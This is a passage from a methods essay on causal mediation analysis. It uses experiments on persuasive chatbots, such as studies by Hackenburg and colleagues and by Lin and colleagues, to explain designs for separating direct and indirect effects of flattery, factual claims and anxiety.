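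This limits what developers can learn about falsehoods. With the right data, a developer could estimate how much of an effect began with praise, including everything the praise led to. It is harder to estimate how much passed through accepted falsehoods if praise made people both more willing to accept them and more willing to defer. She can instead estimate a combined effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* describes treating several mediators *en bloc*, as one joint mediator. In the linear example, this would give the 8 points that pass through flattery or accepted claims, but she couldn't tell from that total which of the two to fix.

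Splitting the treatment into components has a similar limit. Robins and colleagues prove that, under the kind of causal model Pearl uses, this approach remains closely related to the one based on cross-world counterfactuals except when there is a recanting witness.

### Three experiments with two mediators each

Political scientists had run into the problem long before chatbots. Imai and Yamamoto (2013), in *Identification and Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Causal Mechanisms*, reanalysed three experiments in which people read a news article that framed an issue in one way or another. Imai summarised the designs in slides for a talk about the work:

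| Original experiment | People | Article | Main mediator | Other mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Druckman and Nelson (2003) | 261 | Campaign finance reform, stressing good or bad effects | Perceived importance of free speech | Belief about what the reform would do |
| Slothuus (2008) | 408 | A social welfare reform bill | Perceived importance of the issues | Beliefs about the content of the issue |
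| Brader, Valentino and Suhay (2008) | 354 | Immigration, stressing good or bad aspects, with immigrants of different ethnicities | Anxiety | Perceived harm from more immigration |

The outcome was always the reader's opinion of the policy. In each case the second mediator could easily influence the first. For example, someone who comes to believe that immigration will do harm may become anxious as a result, but the belief may also lead her to oppose immigration whether or not she is anxious. An analysis of anxiety alone would then attribute some of the belief's effect to anxiety. This casts doubt on the earlier estimate that 54 per cent of the effect of the threatening Latino story came through anxiety.

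Researchers often put all the mediators into one regression and multiply coefficients, as Salvi and colleagues did with eleven sales strategies. Imai and Yamamoto show that this method is valid only if the mediators don't influence each other, in which case the researcher could have analysed them one at a time. A remaining correlation between the mediators among people with the same treatment and covariates is a warning that this assumption may be false.

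Their alternative lets the second mediator affect both the first mediator and the outcome. It assumes that the second mediator is as good as random given the treatment and covariates, and that the first is as good as random given all of these. Because of the recanting witness, it also needs an assumption about interaction:

Y(1, m, W(1)) − Y(0, m, W(0)) = B + C × m

W is the second mediator, such as perceived harm, and m is the value of the first, such as anxiety. B can differ from person to person, but C must be the same for everyone. If each point of anxiety makes the threatening article 2 points more effective for one reader, it must do so for every reader. Imai and Yamamoto relax this assumption by letting C vary between people with a standard deviation of σ, and calculate how large σ must be before the indirect effect could be zero.

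The fullest figures are for the campaign finance experiment. Assuming independent mediators, the perceived importance of free speech accounted for 28.6 per cent of the article's effect, with an interval for the indirect effect from 0.025 to 0.625. Dropping that assumption but keeping C the same for everyone hardly changed the estimate, and the 90 per cent interval ran from −0.021 to 0.648. The indirect effect could be zero once σ reached 0.195, about half its largest possible value. At that value of σ, differences between people in the interaction would explain 15.9 per cent of the variation in support for the reform.

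Imai and Yamamoto conclude from the three experiments that the original findings were "highly reliant" on the independence of the mechanisms. In the campaign finance experiment, the statistical significance relied on independence more than the estimate did. The interval went from barely excluding zero to barely including it. The larger weakness is that the new estimate is valid only if C is the same for every reader, which there is little reason to believe.

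The new method also requires the researcher to know which mediator comes first. In the immigration experiment, perceived harm may cause anxiety, but anxiety may also lead readers to look for harms. If both happen, neither order is right. Similarly, the facts a user remembers about stoves may frighten her, and her fear may affect which facts she remembers.

### Drawing the mediator at random

Interventional effects avoid asking what mediator value each person would have had under the other treatment. Instead, they give each person a value drawn at random from the values found among similar people under that treatment. If G(t) is such a draw for chatbot t, the definitions are:

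Interventional indirect effect = E[ Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0)) ]

Interventional direct effect = E[ Y(1, G(0)) − Y(0, G(0)) ]

According to Miles, Robins first discussed an average of this kind in 2003, and VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins gave the most widely used definitions in 2014. Researchers can estimate these effects even with a post-treatment confounder, provided they have measured it and no other confounders remain. They don't need to assume cross-world independence, because the draw is random by definition.

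The two populations of 30 people illustrate this drawback. With the arguing chatbot, two-thirds of people trust it. If two-thirds accept the figure at random, belief rises by an average of 12 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 5.3 points, and if only one-third accept it, by 12 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 2.7 points. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 2.7 points in both populations, but it is a different quantity from the natural indirect effect, which is 8 points in one population and 4 in the other.

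The interventional effects also add up to only 5.3 points, although the chatbot's total effect is 8. A belief changes only if a person both accepts the figure and trusts the chatbot, and in reality the same people do both. The sum falls short because the random draw gives acceptance to some people who don't trust the chatbot and takes it from some who do. Many researchers, including Vansteelandt and Daniel, have worked with definitions of this kind, and one later adaptation divides the ordinary total effect exactly, even with several mediators.

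Miles's more fundamental objection is that interventional effects can be nonzero even when the treatment changes nobody's outcome through the mediator. He proposes that any measure of an indirect effect should be zero in that case, and he calls this the sharp null criterion.

Suppose half the users become suspicious of the arguing chatbot and the other half don't. Feeling flattered would make the suspicious users less wary and raise their belief by 10 points. It would have no effect on the others, who were already persuaded by the arguments.

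| Users of the arguing chatbot | Flattered by the neutral chatbot | Flattered by the arguing chatbot | Effect of feeling flattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious half | 20% | 20%, the same people | 10 points |
| Other half | 20% | 60% | 0 points |

The arguing chatbot makes 40 per cent of people feel flattered, and the neutral one 20 per cent. The extra people it flatters have beliefs that don't depend on flattery, so the extra flattery changes nobody's belief. If researchers assigned these feelings at random at the same rates, an extra 20 people in every 100 would feel flattered, and 10 of them would be suspicious people whose beliefs would each move by 10 points. Averaged over all 100 people, the interventional indirect effect is therefore 1 point. Intermediate outcome tests can fail for the same reason.

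One reply is that interventional effects have a clear meaning even if they don't measure mediation. They describe what would happen if someone changed how common a feeling is without regard to who has it, and Miles accepts that they have causal interpretations of this sort. But restricting compliments doesn't distribute feelings at random. In the example, a rule that reduced flattery to the neutral chatbot's level wouldn't change anyone's belief, whereas the interventional effect implies a reduction of 1 point.

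Another reply is to add assumptions under which a non-zero interventional effect implies that someone was affected through the mediator. Miles considers several and finds that under most of them researchers could also estimate the natural indirect effect, so the interventional effect no longer has a clear advantage. It remains useful for questions about shifting a distribution, but on its own it can't show that flattery changed any user's mind.

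Some newer methods avoid the random draw. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes each person's mediators as little as possible while making the group's values match those found under the other treatment. With a single numerical mediator, someone who felt more flattered than 70 per cent of her own group would be given the flattery score at the same rank in the other group. With several mediators, the method follows the order of the causal graph and adjusts each one in light of the changes already made. Every person gets a definite value, but the data can't show that she would have kept her rank. To interpret the results as direct and indirect effects, Fernandes Machado and colleagues must still assume that the treatment causes no confounding.

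### From one turn to the next

So far, each mediator has had a single value, as if the user felt flattered once and accepted all the chatbot's claims at once. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Mediation Analysis with Time-Varying Exposures and Mediators*, observe that almost all the earlier causal literature on mediation considered one exposure, one mediator and one outcome. In a conversation, the chatbot's first message changes the user's belief, she replies, and the chatbot's second message depends on her reply. Her belief after the first turn therefore affects both the second message and her final belief.

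Suppose 100 people talk to the arguing chatbot. After its first message, 50 of them rate the claim about stoves at 80 and the other 50 rate it at 60. The chatbot compliments the people who agree with it, which has no effect, and gives the others a frightening statistic, which raises their belief by 5 points. The complimented users finish at 80 and the frightened ones at 65. An analyst who compares only the final ratings would wrongly conclude that compliments work 15 points better than fear.

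Here the chatbot never compliments a doubter or frightens someone who agrees, so people with the same belief after the first turn can't be compared by whether they were complimented or frightened. If they could, adjusting for that belief would correct the comparison. But this belief is a mediator for the first message as well as a confounder for the second. The first message worked by changing it, so holding it constant removes that message's effect.

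Miles notes that post-treatment confounding is a worse problem when exposures vary over time. Some path-specific effects remain identifiable, but he considers it extremely unlikely that researchers could identify an equivalent of the natural indirect effect. The criterion of Avin and colleagues suggests which questions might still be answerable in a chatbot experiment. An instruction to flatter people has an arrow to the chatbot's message in every turn. Blocking all of these arrows except the first gives the effect of flattering the user once and letting everything else follow, including her warmer reply and the chatbot's response to it. Researchers can study this effect by withdrawing the instruction after the first turn. They can't learn from this how much of the effect came through the user's feelings in the fifth turn, because those feelings depend on earlier beliefs that also affect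 the final rating by other routes.

Researchers can also ask controlled questions, such as what people would believe if the chatbot used a calm tone in every turn. They can answer this without cross-world assumptions if they have measured everything in each turn that affects both the next message and the final belief. This requires asking users what they believe after every message, which may change the conversation. There are also many possible histories to account for. With two kinds of message and two possible reactions in each turn, a ten-turn conversation has 4¹⁰, or about a million. Most would never occur in an experiment with a few thousand people, so the analyst has to use a statistical model to estimate what people would believe after the histories that weren't observed.

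## Assigning the mediator at random

The models need so many assumptions because nobody assigned the mediators at random. Randomising the mediator as well as the chatbot would remove the confounding between mediator and belief, but it would still not show how much of the chatbot's effect came through the mediator.

### The causal-chain fallacy

Many researchers run two experiments in turn. The first shows that the arguing chatbot makes people more anxious. The second leaves out the chatbot, makes a random half of the participants anxious by other means, and shows that this raises their belief that stoves are dangerous. In their paper on experimental designs, Imai and colleagues warn that the chatbot's indirect effect on belief through anxiety can be negative even when both of these effects are positive on average.

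| Share of people | Chatbot's effect on anxiety | Effect of one point of anxiety on belief | Effect through anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| 40% | −1 | +4 | −4 |
| Average | +0.8 | +1.0 | −2.8 |

In this invented example, the chatbot makes the larger group more anxious, and their anxiety leads them to dismiss the message. Its precise figures calm the smaller group, who would have believed the message more if they had stayed anxious. The chatbot's effect through anxiety lowers belief in both groups, but a researcher who multiplies its average effect on anxiety by the average effect of anxiety on belief gets +0.8.

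The total effect may not reveal the mistake. If everything else about the chatbot adds 5 points, the total effect is 2.2, and preventing the chatbot from changing anyone's anxiety would raise it to 5. But the researcher sees that the chatbot raises both anxiety and belief, knows that anxiety raises belief, and concludes that anxiety accounts for 0.8 of the 2.2 points.

If a is the chatbot's effect on a person's anxiety and b is the effect of a point of anxiety on her belief, the average indirect effect in a linear model without interaction is:

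E[ a × b ] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The first experiment estimates E[a] and the second estimates E[b]. The covariance, −3.6 in the example, depends on both effects in the same person, and nobody can observe either one. The covariance is zero if one of the effects is the same for everyone. Otherwise, researchers can only look for characteristics, measured beforehand, that predict both effects, and multiply the average effects within each group of people who share those characteristics.

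In the published discussion of the paper, the psychologist David Kenny defended multiplication when the effects are linear and there is no interaction. He preferred a single experiment that manipulates and measures both variables, partly because the separate links are informative. With both links, a researcher can tell whether a chatbot failed to frighten people or frightened them without changing their minds. That is a good reason to report both, but doing so does not remove the covariance.

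### The parallel design

Imai and colleagues propose running two experiments side by side and assigning people to one or the other at random. The first randomises only the chatbot and leaves the mediator alone. The second randomises both. The researcher takes the total effect from the first and subtracts the direct effect found in the second:

Indirect effect = { E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] } in the first experiment − Σ { E[Y | T = 1, M = m] − E[Y | T = 0, M = m] } × P(M = m) in the second

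The sum runs over the values of the mediator, weighted by how many people the experimenter assigned to each.

Suppose the mediator is acceptance of an accurate figure for smoke particles. In the second experiment, a doctor's leaflet could give some participants the figure before they talk to either chatbot. Giving it to everyone would be enough if the direct effect were the same at every value of the mediator. In that case, if the chatbots differed by 10 points in the first experiment and by 6 among people who already accepted the figure, the remaining 4 points would be the indirect effect. But a leaflet can't guarantee acceptance, and keeping people from accepting the figure is even harder because the arguing chatbot may tell them about it.

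The subtraction also depends on the absence of interaction between chatbot and mediator in each person:

Y(1, m) − Y(1, m′) = Y(0, m) − Y(0, m′)

In words, the mediator must change a person's belief by the same amount whichever chatbot she talks to. The earlier flattery example breaks this rule, because the arguing chatbot's direct effect is 6 points without flattery and 10 with it. If the experimenter flattered a random half of the participants, the average direct effect would be 8 and the formula would give 9.8 − 8 = 1.8 points. The natural indirect effects in that example were 3.0 and 1.0. The formula would give 3.0 if 20 per cent of participants were flattered and 1.0 if 70 per cent were, so its result depends on the proportion the experimenter chooses.

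In that example, the second experiment would at least reveal the interaction. Imai and colleagues describe a population in which interactions cancel out and the averages give no sign of them. Translated into flattery, it has two equal halves:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot flatters them? | Only the arguing one | Only the neutral one |
| When does the arguing chatbot convince them? | Only if they feel flattered | Only if they don't |
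| When are they convinced after the neutral chatbot? | Only if they don't feel flattered | Only if they do |

In the first experiment, everyone is convinced after either chatbot, so the total effect is 0. In the second, half the people are convinced in each of the four groups, so the direct effect also appears to be 0. The formula therefore gives an indirect effect of 0. But if people talked to the arguing chatbot and felt only as flattered as the neutral one would have made them feel, none of them would be convinced. The true indirect effect with the arguing chatbot is therefore 1, or 100 percentage points, and a direct effect of −1 cancels it.

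The two experiments together still give reason for caution, because everyone who naturally felt flattered by the arguing chatbot was convinced, compared with half of those whom the experimenter flattered. Thomas Richardson and James Robins pointed out in the discussion that this comparison can test for ordinary confounding between mediator and outcome, provided that an assigned feeling has the same effect as a natural one. This test isn't possible with a single experiment, and even the parallel design can't test the cross-world part of sequential ignorability.

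Guanglei Hong suggested a version that allows interaction. Researchers use the first experiment to predict, from characteristics measured beforehand, how likely each chatbot is to flatter a given kind of person. In the second experiment, they assign the feeling with those probabilities and reweight the results for the arguing chatbot:

weight = P(M(0) = m | X) / P(M(1) = m | X)

If everyone has the probabilities from the earlier example, flattered people get a weight of 0.2 / 0.7 and the others get a weight of 0.8 / 0.3. The weighted average is 7.2 points, as before, and the indirect effect is 3.0 points. This calculation still assumes cross-world independence among people with the same characteristics. Good predictors make that assumption more plausible but don't prove it.

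Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale, as Theis Lange noted. If flattery raises a person's belief from 20 to 40 with the neutral chatbot and from 40 to 80 with the arguing one, there is an interaction when the effect is measured in points but not when it is measured in proportions, since belief doubles both times. A theory about why people are persuaded by flattery will seldom specify the scale on which flattery's effect is constant.

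### Assigned feelings and natural ones

We can learn about the mechanism from the second experiment only if the consistency assumption holds, which means that a mediator value set by the experimenter must have the same effect as that value arising by itself. David Draper gave the example of an imagined contraceptive pill for men. A man who chooses to take it probably behaves differently from one whom an experimenter assigned to take it.

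Feelings raise a further difficulty, because the feeling that researchers induce may be about the wrong thing. Researchers can make participants anxious by asking them to write about a frightening event in their own lives. Someone who has just described a car crash may report the same anxiety score as someone who has heard about wood smoke, but anxiety about a crash may have little influence on what she thinks of stoves. If an experiment found that such anxiety had no effect on beliefs about stoves, fear of smoke could still affect them.

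Praise is easier to match, because the experimenter can have the neutral chatbot give the same kind of compliments as the arguing one. But the same words can mean different things in the two conversations. "You ask sharp questions" is a pleasantry in a chat about beaches, but in an argument it may suggest that a sharp person would agree. When the experimenter supplies facts, people may give more weight to a figure from a doctor's leaflet than to the same figure from a chatbot that is obviously arguing a case, because they trust the leaflet more.

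Imai and colleagues found a better case in neuroscience. In an experiment by Knoch and colleagues, participants accepted or rejected divisions of money while magnetic pulses dampened activity in a part of the brain thought to govern reactions to unfairness. Everyone wore the same apparatus and nobody knew whether it was active, so participants had no reason to change their behaviour just because someone was manipulating them. This made the consistency assumption plausible. But the manipulation had a larger effect on responses to unfair offers than to fair ones, which made the assumption of no interaction implausible.

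### The crossover design

The crossover design doesn't need that second assumption. Each person talks to both chatbots, in random order. In the first period, the experimenter lets the mediator vary naturally. In the second, the experimenter switches the chatbot and holds the mediator at the value it had in the first.

Take a person who starts with the neutral chatbot and doesn't feel flattered. She then talks to the arguing chatbot, and the experimenter somehow keeps her from feeling flattered. Her second belief is Y(1, M(0)), the cross-world outcome that no ordinary experiment contains. If T is the chatbot a person talks to first, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the outcomes of the two periods, then:

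NIE(1) = E[ Y₁ | T = 1 ] − E[ Y₂ | T = 0 ]

NIE(0) = E[ Y₂ | T = 1 ] − E[ Y₁ | T = 0 ]

With the earlier flattery figures, these are 10.2 − 7.2 = 3.0 points and 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 point.

This design assumes that nothing carries over from one period to the next. A conversation meant to change beliefs is likely to violate this assumption. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained. If 40 per cent of the arguing chatbot's 10.2 points persisted into the second period, and researchers measured both outcomes from the person's original rating, the average of Y₂ for people who began with the arguing chatbot would be about 5.5 instead of 1.4. The second formula would then give 5.1 points instead of 1.0.

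Carry-over is less of a problem for the first formula, because its second-period result comes only from people who began with the neutral chatbot, which hardly changed their beliefs. Researchers who want the effect of flattery among people who heard the arguments could therefore leave out the order that starts with the arguing chatbot. Some carry-over might remain, because the arguing chatbot may seem pushier after a pleasant chat about travel. The researchers can check for this by not manipulating the mediator for a random subgroup in the second period and comparing that subgroup with people who met the arguing chatbot first.

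A longer gap between conversations may help when the treatment is mild. Hainmueller and Hiscox asked Americans about high-skilled and low-skilled immigrants two weeks apart and found little carry-over, but they changed only the question and did not try to persuade anyone. Two weeks would probably be too short for the stove experiment when the arguing chatbot comes first.

The most convincing crossover that Imai and colleagues describe replaces the person with a document. Researchers would collect real résumés from Black job applicants and send them to employers, some with the original name and some with a name that sounds white, leaving everything else at its natural value. Different employers would receive the two versions at the same time, so no employer would remember the other version. Fabrizia Mealli, who was sceptical of the approach in general, thought it most convincing in cases like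 this, where researchers don't have to manipulate a human being. Researchers can't use the same method to copy one user's feeling of being flattered into another user.

### Encouraging a feeling

Researchers can rarely set anxiety to an exact level, but they can raise or lower it. The parallel encouragement design randomly splits the sample into two groups. One group takes part in the ordinary stove experiment. In the other, the experimenter randomises the chatbot and also asks some people to write about a frightening event, some about a calming one, and some about nothing in particular.

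Researchers who can't control anxiety perfectly must instead assume that the writing task affects belief only by changing anxiety, and that it never moves anyone's anxiety in the opposite direction to the one intended. Imai and colleagues mention problems with both assumptions: a participant may take a request for bad memories as a hint that the study is about something bad, and writing about fear can relieve it. Presenting the task as a separate study would reduce the first problem. Addressing the second requires a task that researchers have already tested for this purpose.

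Suppose that, with the arguing chatbot, the frightening task raises the share of anxious people from 30 to 50 per cent and increases average belief by 2 points. If both assumptions hold, anxiety raised belief by 2 / 0.2 = 10 points among the 20 per cent of people whom the task made anxious. Statisticians call these people compliers and call the task an instrument, meaning a randomised variable that affects the outcome only through the mediator.

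The 10 points are the effect of anxiety, not the indirect effect of the chatbot. The latter also depends on whether the chatbot makes the same people anxious, and the design usually yields a range for it. Imai and colleagues calculated such ranges for a simulated population that could have produced the results of the immigration experiment. In percentage points of opposition to immigration, the indirect effects with the threatening story are:

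| Design | Whose effect? | True value | Range without further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the story randomised | Everyone | 30 | −18 to 83 |
| Parallel | Everyone | 30 | 9 to 69 |
| Parallel encouragement | Everyone | 30 | 3 to 72 |
| Parallel encouragement | Compliers | 39 | 9 to 69 |

Both new designs show that the effect is positive, which the ordinary experiment can't do. This conclusion depends only on the assumptions built into each design and doesn't require ruling out interaction. But the ranges are still about 60 to 70 points wide, and they don't include the uncertainty from the limited number of participants. The indirect effect with the other stories was close to zero, and even the parallel design could not determine its sign.

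The compliers made up 73 per cent of the simulated population with the threatening story and 39 per cent with the other stories. Researchers cannot identify individual compliers, because they see each person's anxiety after only one task. Carlo Berzuini also questioned whether compliers form a stable group, because a person who becomes anxious after a writing task today may not tomorrow.

A crossover version requires less control over the mediator than the ordinary crossover. In the second period, researchers push a random half of the participants towards the level of anxiety they felt in the first. If anxiety has only two levels, researchers can estimate the indirect effect for people who return to their first level only if pushed. They must also assume that nothing carries over from the first period to the second, and that the push stops nobody from returning to their first level. The effect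 may be quite different for people who were too anxious, or too calm, for any writing task to affect them.

### Three threats to experiments on mediators

Bullock, Green and Ha set out the main doubts about this approach in *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?* (2010). An intervention on one mediator may also change others, or may change the intended mediator only in some people. People may also differ in how they respond to both the treatment and the mediator, as in the causal-chain example. Bullock and Green returned to these doubts in the discussion of the paper by Imai and colleagues, and remained sceptical that any experimental design could convincingly estimate direct or indirect effects in the social sciences.

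In chatbot studies, the most serious threat is probably that the intervention also affects other mediators. Suppose the frightening writing task also makes everyone think about danger in general, which adds 1 point to belief whether or not they become anxious. Average belief then rises by 3 points instead of 2, and the estimated effect of anxiety becomes 3 / 0.2 = 15 points instead of 10, because the calculation attributes everyone's extra point to the 20 per cent whose anxiety changed. Side effects like this distort the estimate more when the intervention has less effect on its intended mediator.

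Imai and colleagues accept that manipulating one mechanism on its own may be difficult, and recommend methods for several mediators at once. Those methods bring back assumptions that randomising the mediator was meant to avoid. A more practical check is to use several interventions with different side effects. If a writing task, a film clip and a piece of music all give similar estimates of how much a one-point increase in anxiety changes belief, the result is harder to attribute to a peculiarity of one of them. If the estimates differ, at least one intervention may affect belief other than through anxiety, or the interventions may have made different people anxious.

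That second explanation is the threat from partial response. Researchers can address it by limiting their conclusion to compliers or by reporting a range for everyone. Both approaches avoid overclaiming, but neither is much help to a developer who wants to know what will happen to users in general.

To handle differences in how people respond, Imai and colleagues suggest running the parallel design separately within groups of similar people, and calculating how the estimate would change if interactions varied within those groups. How well this works depends on how well the researcher knows what makes people similar. In the stove experiment, the researcher might be able to separate worriers from others, but couldn't separate people who dismiss frightening messages from people who act on them without a way to tell them apart beforehand.

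Bullock and Green would rather estimate the chatbot's effect on the mediator and the mediator's effect on belief, and postpone estimating the indirect effect until researchers know much more. Imai and colleagues reply that most work in medicine and the social sciences depends on some untestable assumption, and that the parallel design loses only statistical power, since it includes the ordinary experiment. If half the participants move to the second experiment and its four groups are equal in size, the standard error of the indirect effect is about twice that of the total effect estimated from the whole sample, so matching that precision would take about four times as many people.

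The extra effort may be worthwhile for supplied facts, because an experimenter can give everyone the same accurate figure and check whether they accept it. Bullock and Green's advice seems better for feelings. Still, if a second experiment did hold constant how flattered people feel, it would yield the controlled direct effect, which is enough to assess a ban on flattery.

### Prompts as instruments

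An experimenter can also apply the encouragement to the chatbot instead of the user. Instructions change what a model writes, and researchers can assign many instructions at random. *Designing trials of complex interventions for efficacy and mechanisms evaluation* recommends a similar approach for mental health, which it calls "parallel trials". In these trials, several interventions run at the same time with the same measurements, so that assignment to an intervention can serve as an instrument for the mechanism.

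Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight prompts to the model in each conversation. In one prompt, they asked the model for plenty of facts and evidence. In others, they asked it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, say what other people think, or listen to the person's views before arguing. In a basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

The information prompt shifted opinion by 10.6 points compared with the control group, and the basic prompt by 8.3. The next-best prompt was about 1.4 points more persuasive than the basic one, while the prompts to listen first and to appeal to moral values were less persuasive. The information prompt also produced the most checkable claims. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

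Comparing prompts is better than comparing conversations, because curious users were equally likely to get any prompt. Random assignment therefore removes the problem that Salvi and colleagues could not rule out in their study of sales tactics. It does not show that the claims produced the persuasion, because a prompt may change belief by another route. For prompt j:

effect on belief = β × effect on claims + dⱼ

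Here β is the effect of one claim and dⱼ is the effect of everything else prompt j does. The slope across prompts equals β only if dⱼ is unrelated to the number of claims. For example, suppose three prompts add 0, 5 and 10 claims, each worth 0.1 points. If the prompts also make the model sound more expert, which adds 0, 1 and 2 points, their total effects are 0, 1.5 and 3 points. These results lie exactly on a straight line with a slope of 0.30, three times the true effect of a claim.

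The real prompts probably have such side effects. A model that presents a lot of evidence may also write longer and more confident messages, and one that first listens to the user has less of the conversation left for arguing. For the most persuasive models, the information prompt also reduced accuracy. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under that prompt and 78 per cent under the others. Because the prompt increased both the number of claims and the proportion that were false, it can't separate the information path from the path through misleading claims.

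The study's own figures allow a rough check on the slope of 0.30 points per claim. Besides varying the prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues randomised whether a reward model chose the replies. In the open-source models they had trained for general conversation, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At that slope, persuasion should have risen by about 0.3 points, but it rose by 2.3. In models already trained by their developers, the reward model added 0.32 claims in the third study. Persuasion should have risen by 0.1 points, but it rose by 0.8.

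The reward model may have selected replies with better claims, not just more of them, or replies that persuaded people in some other way. Either way, the number of claims explains only a small part of its effect. The 0.32 figure is imprecise, but doubling it would still leave most of the gain unexplained. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the rise in both claims and persuasion as further evidence that information is a key mechanism. The direction of the changes supports this, but their sizes suggest that something else mattered more in this case.

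In a second analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues used all the randomised conditions. They first predicted the average number of claims in each condition from the study, the AI model, its training, the prompt and whether the model had personal information about the user. They then tested how well this predicted number accounted for differences in persuasion, compared with a statistical model that predicted changes in attitude directly. The predicted number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75 per cent when the analysis included only AI models trained by their developers.

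Both percentages describe differences between conditions, not the whole effect of a conversation, so neither is a proportion mediated. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, and the average condition shifted opinion by 9.4 points. Even if each claim caused a shift of 0.30 points, 5.6 claims would account for only 1.7 points, or 18 per cent of the average shift. The first few claims could matter more than later ones, but we can't tell from a slope fitted across prompts what would happen in a conversation with no claims.

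The same slope predicts well at the other extreme. Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to pick out the conversations most likely to persuade, and found an average effect of 15.9 points and 22.1 claims per conversation. The slope predicts a gain of about 5 points from the extra 16.5 claims, and the actual gain was 6.5. The number of claims is a useful sign of how persuasive a chatbot will be in conditions like these. But a developer could not rely on it to predict the effect of cutting ten claims from every conversation, because a prompt that produces fewer claims also changes what else the chatbot says.

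## Removing one component from the conversation

In a component removal experiment, researchers remove one ingredient of the conversation, such as factual claims, for a randomly chosen group of participants. A developer can use this to learn what cutting that ingredient would do. The researchers control only what the chatbot writes, so they don't have to make anyone anxious or get anyone to accept a figure.

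Suppose the arguing chatbot raises belief by 10 points compared with the neutral one, but by only 4 when its instructions forbid factual claims about stoves. The groups are alike on average, so the ban reduced the effect by 6 points. How much researchers can learn from this about how people changed their minds depends on what else they are willing to assume.

### What the missing points measure

Bullock and Green doubted that experiments could convincingly estimate indirect effects. In *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* (2021), they proposed a less ambitious method called implicit-mediation analysis. Researchers add or subtract features of the treatment that should affect some mediators and not others, without setting a mediator directly or relying on a regression of the outcome on it. A post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes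 the approach as using several manipulations that researchers expect to differ in intensity.

To study flattery, researchers could compare the full stove chatbot with a version that gives no compliments and another that gives twice as many as the full one. If belief rises with the number of compliments, flattery becomes a more plausible explanation. But anything else that varies with the compliments, such as how attentive the chatbot seems, could produce the same pattern. The method therefore supports conclusions about components, such as compliments, and gives clues about mediators, such as feeling flattered. To estimate the effect of feeling flattered, researchers need the same assumptions as they do for writing tasks and prompts.

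The 6 points are also an eliminated effect, the total effect of 10 minus the controlled direct effect of 4. An eliminated effect usually combines an indirect effect with an interaction, but this case is simpler. Let M be the number of claims about stoves in the messages. The neutral chatbot talks about travel, so M(0) is zero for everyone, and:

Eliminated effect = E[ Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, 0) ] − E[ Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) ] = E[ Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, 0) ]

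Since Y(1, 0) equals Y(1, M(0)), this is the natural indirect effect of the claims with the arguing chatbot. Researchers can estimate it without assuming cross-world independence, because they know every person's M(0). They still have to assume that the ban changes nothing in the messages except the claims. If the control chatbot also makes claims, for instance because it argues for the opposite conclusion, researchers have to remove the claims from both chatbots. The eliminated effect may then again include an interaction.

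Researchers should also check that the chatbot followed the ban. If it makes the banned claims as usual in a quarter of conversations, the experiment will find a loss of 4.5 points instead of 6. A small loss can therefore mean either that the claims had little effect or that the chatbot kept making them.

So far, M has been a feature of the messages. To draw conclusions about the user's state, such as her acceptance of a figure for smoke particles, researchers can use separable effects, the idea behind the nicotine-free cigarette. They treat the chatbot as two treatments that normally come together, the claims (F) and the rest of the conversation (R):

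Effect of the claims = E[ Y(F = 1, R = 1) ] − E[ Y(F = 0, R = 1) ] = 6

Effect of the rest = E[ Y(F = 0, R = 1) ] − E[ Y(F = 0, R = 0) ] = 4

The 6 points equal the indirect effect through acceptance if two conditions hold: the claims change belief only when people accept them, and the rest of the conversation doesn't influence what people accept. Researchers can partly check the second condition by asking people what they accept. If people accept more about smoke after the claim-free chatbot than after the neutral one, perhaps because its confident tone suggests that evidence exists, then part of the effect through acceptance is in the 4 points. If the claims also persuade people by making the chatbot look expert, the 6 points include an effect that doesn't go through acceptance.

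Researchers can also use separable effects to test ordinary mediation analysis. In the earlier flattery example, the formula predicted a change of 7.2 points if the arguing chatbot flattered people no more than the neutral one did. Researchers could check this prediction by building a version of the arguing chatbot without compliments and measuring the change. A result close to 7.2 would support the analysis. If the result were 9, either sequential ignorability would be false or the compliments would not meet the equivalent conditions for flattery.

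### Election chatbots without facts

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, removed facts from political conversations during the 2025 election campaigns in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned 1,530 Canadians to a chatbot that argued for either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and 2,118 Poles to one that argued for either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. They also randomised the chatbots' instructions on how to persuade. Afterwards, participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100.

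Neither analysis includes a neutral chatbot, so the effects below are differences between people who heard arguments for opposite sides. An effect of 10 points means that people moved about 5 points in each direction.

| Country and instructions | Effect (points) | Reduction from the full version | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, full version | 10.0 | | |
| Canada, no facts | 4.2 | 5.9 | 2.5 to 9.3 |
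| Poland, full version | 9.9 | | |
| Poland, no facts | 2.2 | 7.7 | 3.7 to 11.8 |
| Poland, not personalised | 8.4 | 1.6 | −2.9 to 6.0 |
| Poland, no advice on how to persuade | 8.1 | 1.8 | −2.7 to 6.3 |

When the chatbots were banned from using facts, their effect fell by 59 per cent in Canada and 78 per cent in Poland. These losses are eliminated effects, since the ban applied to the chatbots on both sides. They are also better evidence than a count of tactics in the transcripts, because the ban was random and didn't depend on how the user behaved. When Lin and colleagues coded the chatbots' strategies, they left out direct answers to objections, because a chatbot gives more of these to users who raise more objections, and such users are probably harder to persuade.

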